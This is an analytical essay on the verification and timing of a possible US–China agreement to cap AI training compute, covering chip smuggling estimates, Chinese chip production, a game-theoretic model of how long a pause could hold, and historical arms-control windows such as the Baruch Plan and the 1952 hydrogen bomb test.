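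Epoch reached this figure in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists had alleged to be diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. It also estimated the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market and multiplied it by each seller's likely volume. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000. Much of the uncertainty comes from the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch put at about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion. The estimate rests partly on evidence from the alleged cases, most of which courts have not yet tested, and otherwise on informed guesswork.

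Trade records support the same conclusion. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

If China joined a treaty, its officials could probably find many of the smuggled chips. Chinese law doesn't forbid selling them, so their owners have less reason to hide them from Beijing than from Washington. But American negotiators would have to decide whether to believe the total China declared, when the best public estimate of smuggled chips alone has a range more than a million H100s wide. One per cent of the median estimate, 6,600 chips, could reach MIRI's 10²⁴ cap in less than two days.

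Chinese officials would have the same doubts about American declarations. The MIRI researchers expect each side to assume the other is hiding chips, so their proposed treaty would combine declarations with intelligence work, supply records and short-notice inspections. There is little public evidence about whether large secret state-run AI facilities exist. The researchers think they probably don't yet, but could appear as governments come to see AI as decisive for their security.

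### A second supply chain

Taiwan's TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, and the United States uses its influence over the supply chain to restrict who gets them. If China could produce enough good chips by itself, these restrictions would be much less effective.

China is still far from making AI chips on Nvidia's scale. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's best chip is about half as fast as an H100. The company is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips rely on. If it had to use only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. The figures for 2026 are based on reported production and estimates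 of Huawei's memory stocks, but the later ones assume that China won't obtain or develop the advanced chipmaking machines it lacks.

Even a small share of the chip industry's output can be a lot of chips. Chips equivalent to 880,000 H100s would together reach MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 19 minutes if each H100-equivalent performed 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Huawei makes too few chips to keep Chinese companies level with American ones, but a treaty that left out its factories would be ineffective.

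Chinese chip production is a bigger problem for export controls than for a treaty that China signs. Huawei also depends on a few factories, where inspectors could count chips as they would in Taiwan. If China didn't sign, the United States could enforce a limit alone only as long as Chinese companies needed foreign chips.

### Training in many places

Companies currently train their largest models in a few big data centres because chips work together best when they are close enough to exchange data quickly. If companies could link many small sites without losing much speed, a building's size would be a poor guide to whether it was being used to train a large model.

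Scher and Thiergart worry that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run. They point out that an agreement would encourage this. Developers have good reason to concentrate large runs while they are legal, but a state breaking a ban would spread them out. The present concentration of training is therefore weak evidence of how violators would behave under a treaty.

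The size of the threat is unknown. Harack and colleagues only assumed it, Scher and Thiergart treat it as a likely difficulty, and neither group measured how well the method would work at the scale of a leading model. The MIRI treaty would count research on the subject as a danger to verification and allow governments to ban it.

Scher and Thiergart propose capping the rate at which data can enter and leave a group of chips, which may prevent the group from efficiently joining a larger training run. A model answering questions sends out only short pieces of text, while chips training a model together have to exchange far more data. A group of 128 chips could therefore keep fast internal connections and still serve customers over a slow connection to the outside. Inspectors would need physical access to confirm the limit, but they would not have to see the operator's programs.

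### Ability gained outside the large run

Most thresholds are meant to catch the main training run, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, but developers now improve models considerably after that run. OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the best score on an index that combines many tests has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models without this ability. This shows that the size of the main run has become a poorer guide to what a model can do, although the index doesn't measure how much compute went into reasoning training.

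Developers can also gain capability through distillation, which means training a model on answers generated by a more capable one. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at preventing this, which had helped delay the next leading model from the Chinese company Z.AI. If so, distillation must have been saving Z.AI a good deal of work. A cap on the operations in a company's own training run would not count the computation used to train the model it distilled from.

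Governments could write broader rules that count all the compute used to build and refine a model. They would then have to check many smaller jobs, including some that look much like ordinary use.

### What keeps the window open

The most capable models still need enormous amounts of compute. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Some of that money pays for serving customers, so training alone costs less. But a company would be unlikely to spend this much if better algorithms had made large data centres unnecessary.

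Ownership has also become more concentrated. The five largest American owners held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. China's position is weaker than one would expect from its number of companies. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

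These facts help an agreement that covers the leading models, since anyone who wants to overtake them has to build a large model. They do little for an agreement meant to stop anyone from having a fixed, dangerous ability, because that ability gets cheaper to create every year even while the leaders spend more.

Verification can improve as well. The H100 already has counters that record how many operations it performs, though Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a meter because they were designed to find faults, not to resist tampering. A rule for cooperative companies could use them soon, while engineers develop something stronger for rival states. Scher and Thiergart suggest that AI might help, for example if both sides trusted a system to examine a model and report only whether it obeyed the rules. This would require progress in making AI trustworthy, which is part of what the agreements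 are for.

### The American rule of November 2026

A recent American rule is some evidence that control over chips still matters. Chinese companies had been renting advanced American chips in data centres outside China, which let them use the chips without importing them. The rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, was meant to stop them from getting round the restrictions this way, according to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS 2026).

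Suppliers now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing significant computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The limit is a total processing performance of 12 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 750 H100s.

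The rule treats data centres that share work over a network as one, so a company can't stay below the limit by renting a few chips in each of many linked sites. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The government also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the chips might be diverted.

The Chinese company Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times. Z.AI had hoped to finish its next leading model by the end of 2026, but the restrictions could delay it until 2027.

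Unnamed people made this forecast a week after the rule took effect. The companies were also dealing with the new safeguards against distillation, so the two causes are hard to separate. Still, a company with enough Chinese chips, or algorithms good enough to do without them, would have little reason to expect its release schedule to double in length. For now, control over advanced chips gives the United States real influence over who can train a leading model.

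Restrictions also give companies a reason to develop models that need less compute. In the same week, Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and said that a new design let the model match others three to four times as large. If that is right, the pressure that makes the controls effective today is also encouraging progress that will weaken them.

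### Putting a date on it

We can roughly date the second premise from the figures above. Sixteen H100s running for a year can perform about 10²⁴ FLOP. If compute requirements keep falling threefold a year, 16 H100s will be able to match a late-2026 run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over four years, around the beginning of 2031. At that point, a treaty with MIRI's limit on unmonitored chips could no longer reliably prevent people from training models equivalent to today's 10²⁶ FLOP models.

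The date could easily be wrong. A cluster that small would struggle to train a very large model at all, which would push the date back. A discovery as important as the transformer would bring it forward by nearly two years, and a successful research ban could delay it by decades. Analysts could test the estimate each year by measuring how much compute it takes to match a fixed set of 2026 results.

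Monitoring devices outside the chip could be ready well before 2031 if governments funded them soon, but meters inside new chips probably could not. The meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and, by Ansari's estimate, another four years to deploy. Even if work had started in April 2026, they would be in place between late 2031 and 2034.

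## A worked model of an agreement that runs out of time

An agreement signed while its window is open could still fail later, because computing power keeps growing after the signing. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculated how long Plan A could hold, the American and Chinese pause that would leave both countries free to keep building data centres.

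### What Plan A asks for

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A but does not predict it. In its scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. They reach a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and restart in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the plan's call for a "verified slowdown".

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a contributor to the scenario explains the checks. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through the makers' customer records, and move them all into data centres the other side could audit. Engineers would need one to two years to finish the monitoring equipment. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A secret project using the other 1.5 per cent would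 need more than ten years to win a decisive advantage.

The same contributor accepts that a pause can't last forever, since governments may fall out, hidden chips keep working, and training gets cheaper. Gan's model puts a date on one such pressure, the growth of compute.

### Why the response window shrinks

Gan imagines a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Both stop improving their AI, continue their safety research and keep adding chips. The follower then secretly restarts its entire AI programme. The response window is the time the leader has to discover this and restart its own programme before the follower draws level. This window is separate from the window for reaching an agreement.

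The follower is only six months behind, but it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Most of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and Gan assumes that this spread closes about 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month. The spread of ideas accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress at first and fades as the gap narrows, so the follower has to close the last part of the gap mostly through its own research.

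That research gets faster the longer the pause lasts. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute doubles the speed of research, so research speed doubles every year. Gan solves for the catch-up time numerically, but a short formula comes within about 0.2 months of the results:

T ≈ ln(1 + 5.94 ÷ R) ÷ 0.164

T is the catch-up time in months, ln is the natural logarithm, and R is the follower's research speed when it cheats, as a multiple of its speed when the pause began. The 0.164 is the sum of the monthly rate at which ideas spread (0.106) and the monthly growth rate of research speed (0.058). The 5.94 depends on the size of the gap relative to the follower's own research. The formula leaves out a small correction for the follower's AI being weaker and therefore less helpful in research.

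The formula gives 11.8 months at the start, when R is 1, 8.4 months after one year, when R is 2, and 5.5 months after two years, when R is 4. Gan's own figures are 12, 8.61 and 5.74. The leader is still as far ahead in ability as on the first day, so an analyst who tracked only its lead would see no change. Inspectors who needed ten months to discover a breach would be quick enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

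### The four payoffs

A shorter response window matters only if it makes cheating worthwhile, so Gan gives each outcome a payoff. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Control over what follows is worth another 4, which the two would split evenly unless one broke away and the other did not respond. A catastrophe destroys both values. Its probability is 10 per cent if both countries pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Running a programme subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

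| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation: both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Breakout: it advances and the rival does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Race: both advance | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waiting: it pauses while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both governments race and get 1.0 each when they could have had 2.5. Racing is better than waiting while the other side races, so a government that discovered a breach in time would restart its programme, and the other side knows this.

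### The monitoring that deters and the monitoring they would buy

Gan measures monitoring by the average number of times a month that inspectors would detect a breach under way. If that number is m and the response window is w months, they detect it in time with probability 1 − e⁻ᵐʷ. A cheat whom they catch in time gets the race payoff of 1.0, and one who escapes gets 3.2. Cheating does not pay as long as

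3.2 × e⁻ᵐʷ + 1.0 × (1 − e⁻ᵐʷ) ≤ 2.5

This simplifies to e⁻ᵐʷ ≤ 1.5 ÷ 2.2, so m × w must be at least ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or 0.383. Gan calls this number the breakout temptation. The lowest monitoring rate that deters breakout is the temptation divided by the response window. With a 12-month window, that is 0.0319 detections a month, or one every 31 months on average.

Monitoring also lowers each country's payoff by 27 times m. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country would accept more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556 detections a month. The minimum rate needed for deterrence reaches this limit when the response window is 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months. In Gan's simulation, the window shrinks to that length 18.9 months into the pause.

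| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Least monitoring that deters (detections a month) | Cooperation payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

At month 24 inspectors could still deter cheating, but each country would be left with 0.70, less than the 1.0 it would get from racing. Before month 18.9 cooperation is possible in the model, but both governments still race if each expects the other to cheat.

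Plan A's pause is supposed to last 60 months, more than three times as long. The comparison is rough because Gan's example has a 36-month pause and stops AI at an earlier stage, when it can first automate machine learning engineering.

### What moves the date

If monitoring cost half as much, the two countries would need a response window of only 3.45 months, and the agreement would hold through month 31.8. By then so little of the 36-month pause would remain that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheat could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, they would need a window of 13.79 months. They would have only 12 months even on the first day, so no agreement would be possible at any point.

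A slower response would also shorten the agreement. If the leader needed one month to restart its programme, the agreement would last until month 14.8, and if it needed two, until month 10.9.

Gan also considers a treaty that commits both countries to the same safety research, with verification. In the simulation this cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. Gan applies the same cut to the 10 per cent risk in the payoffs, which raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting, and each country becomes willing to pay more for monitoring. The critical response window falls to 5.44 months, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

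A stronger follower brings the date forward. In the main example, the follower does as much research of its own as the leader could do with 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute, and borrows the rest of its progress. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for any agreement at the original price.

By Epoch AI's count, China has about a seventh as much AI computing power as the United States. If both countries devoted the same share to research, China's research speed would be about 37 per cent of the American speed under Gan's rule that speed rises with the square root of compute. In Gan's examples, time runs out after 8.0 months at 27 per cent and after 2.5 months at 42 per cent, so 18.9 months looks too long for China.

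### How much the numbers can bear

Gan writes that there is no evidence to guide the choice of values for survival and control, and the result is sensitive to them. If breakout were worth 4.0 instead of 3.2 and nothing else changed, the temptation would be ln(3.0 ÷ 1.5), or 0.693. The critical window would then be about 12.5 months, and the two countries could never start cooperating. If the leader expected to win 55 per cent of control in a race instead of 50, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the agreement would end at month 10.8.

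The model calculates only the follower's response window. Gan fixes the leader's at 12 months, although a leader that cheated would also benefit from extra compute. If 12 months of full-speed progress were enough for the leader to win, its window would shrink and end the agreement at month 12.4.

The payoffs are also based on milder risks than Gan's simulated scenario, where a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. At that risk, a leader that discovered a breach would rather keep waiting than join the race, so the follower would have no reason to fear discovery. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and after 6.1 months the leader's threat to restart becomes believable. The agreement holds only from then until month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe in a race were 28 per cent, cooperation would be worth so much less that the agreement would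 fail within days.

In the model, monitoring can also deter cheating even when cheating would probably succeed, because it only has to make cheating a bad bet on average. With the minimum monitoring needed to deter, inspectors detect only about 32 per cent of breaches in time, so a government that cheated would succeed about two times in three. Even if both countries bought as much monitoring as they were willing to pay for, inspectors would catch just under half of breaches in time on the first day, when they have the longest to find them. Many defence ministers would refuse to rely on those odds, but catching 90 per cent would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country would buy.

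In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats on the first day overtakes the paused leader. But even if the leader stays paused for all 36 months, it is still the first to build AI that surpasses the best scientists, at month 39.6. To benefit from a breach, the follower must therefore also be able to do something valuable with its temporary lead, such as mounting a cyberattack that the leader can't stop.

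Gan's most important assumption for Plan A is that the follower can secretly restart its whole programme. Under Plan A nearly all the follower's chips would be in audited data centres, leaving only hidden chips to cheat with. If it could use 1.5 per cent of its research compute and could not add to that amount, then with Gan's other inputs it would need nearly three years to catch up, even if it started a year later. The growth of compute shortens the response window only if some of the new chips escape the auditors. A government could still expel the auditors and use every chip openly, which is why Forethought objected to the data centres Plan A would build.

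### What inspectors learn

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses up. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think the expense of monitoring seldom prevents a deal, because inspectors cost very little compared with an arms race. They see the main obstacle as the trade-off between transparency and security. If inspections reveal where a state is weak, the other side may do better by exploiting the weakness than by keeping the agreement. Sometimes any access that would reveal enough to verify compliance would also make the inspected state too vulnerable, so the states sign nothing even though both would gain from an agreement.

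Iraq is their clearest example. It had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons work also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him. The CIA had already placed agents in the inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

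The trade-off also affects which weapons states limit. Between the world wars the great powers capped battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. The powers reached no deal on aircraft or armies, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks had fallen.

Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block a treaty mainly because the other side won't accept inspections intrusive enough to satisfy the hawks. Their cases show that officials worried about exposure in very different periods, but the cases can't show how many treaties states would have signed without that worry, since rivals who fear inspectors usually distrust each other for other reasons too.

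The trade-off is worst when what inspectors must see is in the same building as other secrets. A large data centre may hold a company's trained models, its customers' data and military work. The network devices and trusted data centre that Harack and colleagues propose are meant to let inspectors learn only whether the rules were kept. The negotiators of the 1987 missile treaty used a similar idea at one factory, where a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing how the permitted ones worked.

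If monitoring costs little money, Gan's price of 27 makes more sense as a stand-in for lost secrets. If the price covers only inspectors and equipment, the loss of secrets has to be added to it. No agreement is possible, even on the first day, once the price passes 47, so a security loss of more than 20 per unit of monitoring would be enough to prevent one.

Coe and Vaynman's argument also implies that the shrinking response window is more dangerous. The minimum monitoring needed to deter violations roughly doubles in the first two years of Gan's pause. If more monitoring requires giving inspectors more access, a government that judged their access safe at signing might refuse the access they need two years later.

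### From the life of a pause to the last day for signing

The 18.9 months are counted from the day the pause begins, so they measure how long a signed agreement lasts, not how long governments can wait before signing one. Gan's simulation suggests that if both countries kept racing at full speed, the leader could stop at any point and still have at least 9.9 months before the follower caught up. That is more than the critical 6.89 months, so the response window alone would not end the chance to sign. Governments would instead run out of time to sign because the race at full speed takes only 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best scientists.

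To find the last useful signing date, an analyst would need to rerun the agreement game for each possible date, using the compute, abilities and risks expected by then, and see how long a pause starting on that date would last. The analyst would also need to know the shortest pause worth having. In the simulation, a 12-month pause by both countries lowers the risk of catastrophe from 80 to 27 per cent, but the leader could lower it to 29 per cent by pausing alone. A 24-month pause by both lowers it to 7 per cent. These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country finishes. If the follower's programme carries on instead, the risk after a 24-month pause is 79 per cent.

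The lead time then has to be subtracted from the signing date. Astral Codex Ten's figure of one to two years covers only the equipment. Any negotiating time that does not overlap with the engineering adds to that figure, and the model leaves out elections and changes of leader.

If a pause must last two years to be worth signing, no worthwhile pause is ever available in Gan's main example. Halving the cost of monitoring would make a long enough pause possible, and so would matched safety research, but someone would have to develop the cheaper monitoring, or a way to verify the research, before negotiators could rely on it.

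## Arms control windows said to have been missed

Gan chose the model's payoffs, so the model gives an exact month in which cooperation fails. Historians who say governments missed a real window have to work out what both sides would have accepted, usually with far better records from one side than the other.

### How to judge the claim

A missed opportunity is a better outcome that was available at the time but that nobody took. Any claim that an opportunity was missed is therefore a claim about events that never happened. *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (George and Holl 1997) is about preventing wars, but its way of handling such claims also suits arms control.

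They distinguish three senses of "opportunity". In the strongest, a different policy would have succeeded. In the second, it probably would have. In the weakest, it had some chance of success and was worth trying. A writer can easily collect evidence for the weakest claim and then state the strongest.

Their tests help decide how strong a claim the evidence supports. Somebody at the time must have known of the alternative and been able to carry it out, because a policy that historians thought of later was not an opportunity for anyone. The chain of events between the decision and the better outcome should also be short. If each step has a 70 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have, a two-step claim has a 49 per cent chance of being right, and a five-step claim has a 17 per cent chance. Finally, the decision should have been a turning point, after which the better outcome became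 much harder to reach. If leaders could have made the same choice just as easily a year later, they only postponed it.

In *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations*, the political scientist Deborah Welch Larson adds that an opportunity was missed only if there was a deal that each side preferred, or would have preferred, to no deal. In *Anatomy of Mistrust*, she examines five possible turning points in the Cold War and argues that Soviet and American leaders often had compatible aims but failed to agree because neither trusted the other.

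The words "would have liked" make her test easier to pass, because a historian can always say that a government would have wanted a deal if it had been less suspicious. Sometimes the suspicion was justified. It is safer to look for evidence of what each side wanted, such as an offer, an instruction to its negotiators or a weapon it was already spending heavily to build.

In each of the following cases, somebody warned in writing before the event, so the alternative is not an invention of hindsight.

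### International control of atomic energy, 1944–46

In July 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr sent President Roosevelt a memorandum about the atomic bomb, which American and British scientists were a year away from finishing. Bohr warned that any lead would be temporary and that the weapon would be a permanent danger unless the great powers agreed in good time to control it. He wanted the United States and Britain to tell the Soviet Union about the project while the three were still allies and before the bomb existed, but he gave no date.

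Winston Churchill soon put a stop to the idea, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War*. He and Roosevelt rejected it in a private agreement in September 1944. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, complained to the chemist James Conant in his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that Roosevelt had negotiated with Churchill about post-war atomic relations without asking the American experts, and had only half thought the matter through.

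Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, took up the warning after Roosevelt's death. On April 25, 1945, he told Truman in *Memorandum discussed with the President* (Stimson, 1945) that the United States would probably have the bomb within four months and that no other country could build one for some years, but that the monopoly would not last. He was still cautious about sharing the bomb, and in July he advised Truman to go slowly until the Soviet Union gave its citizens the freedoms its constitution promised.

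By September he had changed his mind. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, dated September 11, Stimson (1945) wrote that demanding internal reform in return for cooperation would only cause resentment. He proposed that the United States consult Britain and then make Moscow a direct offer. The United States would stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same, and it would lock away its existing bombs if all three agreed not to use one without the consent of the other two.

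Stimson's scientists thought the Soviet Union would need between four and twenty years to make a bomb, but he considered the exact timing much less important than Soviet attitudes when the time came. Soviet attitudes were already hardening. If the Americans went on negotiating about other things with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip", he wrote, Russian distrust would grow and relations might be "perhaps irretrievably embittered". The window he was worried about could therefore close years before the first Soviet test, and intelligence services could not have measured how far it had closed.

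His successor, Robert Patterson, pointed to the other closing window, the end of the monopoly. Truman had asked the cabinet for written views after a meeting on September 21, and Patterson supported Stimson's plan in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*. But he stressed, as a fact of the most fundamental importance, that the monopoly could last at most twenty years. This version is easier to check, but it weakens the case for haste, since a president who hears "twenty years" may conclude that he has time.

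Truman and his Secretary of State, James Byrnes, preferred Vannevar Bush's plan to negotiate through the United Nations. Byrnes especially liked that this spared them from dealing directly with the Soviets on matters of substance, according to the US Energy Department's history of the period (OSTI). Stimson had warned against this approach because he thought Moscow would not take seriously a proposal debated by many small nations. When Byrnes asked what would happen to American bombs in the meantime, Bush and General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, said production of bomb material should continue for the moment.

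The result was the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international agency a monopoly over nearly all atomic energy and the right to carry out intrusive inspections. The United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs outlawed first, and the talks failed. The Soviets tested their own bomb in August 1949, within weeks of Stimson's four-year minimum.

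The memoranda show that the alternative was known, and Truman could have sent Stimson's offer. Larson's test is much harder to pass. The Foreign Policy Research Institute says that the Russians were already hard at work on a bomb in 1946 and had no interest in giving it up. Stimson had seen signs of this work a year earlier. His offer would have required the Soviet Union to stop before it had built a bomb, when the Americans had already built several. Even with those bombs locked away, the Americans would still have known how to make more.

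Compliance with Stimson's offer would also have been nearly impossible to verify, though Stalin might have accepted it. Stimson's memorandum has no provision for inspection and relies on his belief that trusting people makes them trustworthy. The Baruch Plan provided for extensive inspection, but Stalin would not accept it. Nobody has produced a proposal that was both verifiable and acceptable to him.

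Success would also have required a long chain of events. Stalin would have had to accept the offer, stop a programme he considered vital and not restart it for decades, while the Americans did the same without being able to see into Soviet laboratories. An approach in 1944 would have come before the bomb had damaged relations, but Soviet spies had already told Moscow about the project, so Stalin would have learned little from an official announcement except that his allies were willing to admit it. The weakest claim, that a direct offer was worth making, is still defensible, because the offer would have had little downside and Washington would have learned something from a refusal.

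### The first hydrogen bomb test, 1952

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms, and it can be hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Truman announced in January 1950 that the United States would work on one. By 1952 American scientists had a promising design and were preparing to test it in the Pacific on November 1, in a shot called Mike.

That spring the State Department appointed a Panel of Consultants on Disarmament. Its members were Bush, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Allen Dulles of the CIA, Dartmouth College president John Dickey, and Joseph Johnson of the Carnegie Endowment. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) cover the panel's first session with officials, on May 6.

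Johnson asked whether the two countries could agree to a "standstill" in armaments. Paul Nitze, the department's head of policy planning, thought it practically impossible, because each side would have to define what counted as a replacement weapon or as training. Near the end of the meeting, Bush made a much simpler suggestion, that the Americans promise not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviets promised the same. The Americans would find out whether Moscow kept its word without anyone having to inspect Soviet territory.

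Bush's proposal avoided Nitze's objection because it concerned a single event, the test of a hydrogen bomb. American aircraft had detected the first Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive particles from the air, and a hydrogen bomb would release far more of them. Secret research would still have been possible, but a country could not find out whether its bomb worked without being detected. It would also have gained little by testing, because the Americans had a device nearly ready and could have responded within months. In terms of Gan's model, the breach would have been discovered at once and the response window would have been comfortable.

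The panel met privately on the same day and, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Files* (1952), chose Oppenheimer as chairman. It also widened its task to ask whether serious work on disarmament could contribute to American security at all, and Oppenheimer warned that the answer might be no. The members were therefore not committed in advance to finding an opening.

In a memorandum that the State Department's *Policy of the United States With Respect to Atomic Energy* places just before papers from September 1952, the panel urged the government to postpone the Mike test. It argued that once the United States had exploded a hydrogen bomb, both sides could no longer promise never to test one. The panel also thought that the next president, whom voters would choose three days after the test, should make the decision. Hans Bethe, a leading bomb physicist, opposed the test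 too. He had lobbied against the crash programme in early 1950 and, as Wellerstein (2012) recounts in *Bethe argues against the MIKE test (1952)*, called the weapon "morally wrong and unwise for our National security" even after Truman had announced it.

In October, senior officials rejected the panel's proposal to postpone the Mike test, and Truman let the test go ahead. Much of the reasoning was already on record in May. The United States was fighting in Korea, and Nitze had said that no limitation of arms could take effect without an armistice. Everyone at the meeting had also agreed that the last thing the country wanted was to stand still alone. Postponing Mike would have been a one-sided step until Moscow replied, which it might not have done.

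Mike exploded with the force of about ten million tons of TNT. The Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that used some fusion in August 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

The sceptics have a good case about Stalin. An essay in The New York Review of Books found no evidence that he or his scientists hesitated over thermonuclear weapons. They knew from their own work, from the spy Klaus Fuchs and from public American statements that such weapons were possible. Stalin would also have had to accept a ban while far behind in ordinary atomic bombs. The two sides might have disagreed about what counted as a hydrogen bomb, because the Soviet device of August 1953, which had been in development for years, got most of its energy from fission.

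Later events are more favourable to the panel. Stalin died in March 1953, four months after Mike, and the two years after his death are the first turning point that Larson examines. In 1955, within three years of Mike, the Soviet Union itself proposed a separate ban on nuclear tests, which led to the 1963 treaty against tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Stalin's death makes the opportunity look better than it looked to the panel, but nobody in September 1952 could have known when he would die, and under George and Holl's first test the panel's advice has to be judged on what its members could have known.

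The claim also depends on whether the missed opportunity was a ban or a delay. For a ban, Truman would have had to postpone the test, the next administration to make the offer, Moscow to accept it and both sides to keep their promise. A delay needed only the postponement, and it might have been useful by itself. Oppenheimer and Bush had told the Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, that Soviet scientists would learn a lot from Mike's fallout. An article from 1990, republished by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), argues that the fallout may well have revealed the essential secret, that the fuel had burned while strongly compressed. British scientists worked out the secret from the debris of the 1955 Soviet test. But Soviet weapons scientists later denied learning anything useful from Mike's fallout, so the value of a delay alone is also uncertain.

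### A ban on multiple warheads, 1969–70

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several nuclear warheads and sends each to a different target. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying a silo. With one warhead on each missile, the attacker would have to fire all its missiles to destroy half of the other side's. With eight on each, it could destroy all 1,000 silos with 250 missiles and have 750 left. Both sides would then have a reason to fire first in a crisis.

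The American multiple-warhead programme began in 1965, partly to overwhelm the missile defences that the Soviet Union was expected to build. If neither side had such defences, the main argument for multiple warheads would disappear, so people who wanted to ban either usually wanted to ban both.

*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) recounts this history from American archives. A July 1968 American intelligence estimate concluded that the United States could detect flight tests of multiple warheads, but that after the testing it could not tell which missiles carried them. Checking missiles in their silos would require on-site inspectors, which Moscow refused to allow. Satellites and radar could therefore be used to verify a ban only if the two sides agreed to it before either had finished testing.

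The first American flight took place on August 16, 1968. Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official who worked on the talks, believed that President Johnson would have proposed a complete ban that autumn, but the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia and the negotiations did not start. In November, Clark Clifford, the outgoing Secretary of Defense, predicted that the new administration could take a year to get back to the same point. The first exploratory talks began in Helsinki almost exactly a year later.

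Senator Edward Brooke, a Republican, wrote to President Nixon on April 16, 1969, asking for an immediate moratorium on testing. In June, 45 members of Congress declared that the nuclear genie would be out of the bottle once the tests were complete and large-scale missile defence had begun. Gerard Smith, head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, proposed "Stop Where We Are", a freeze on missile launchers, missile defences and multiple warheads. He told the National Security Council that leaving a weapon out of an agreement would only "divert the arms race into the permitted channels".

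According to a White House memorandum of June 17, 1969, the United States had conducted seven flight tests of multiple warheads on its Minuteman missile and planned 21 more by June 1970. Smith and Brooke therefore had at most a year before the window closed, and possibly less, since a weapon can be ready for use before its last scheduled test.

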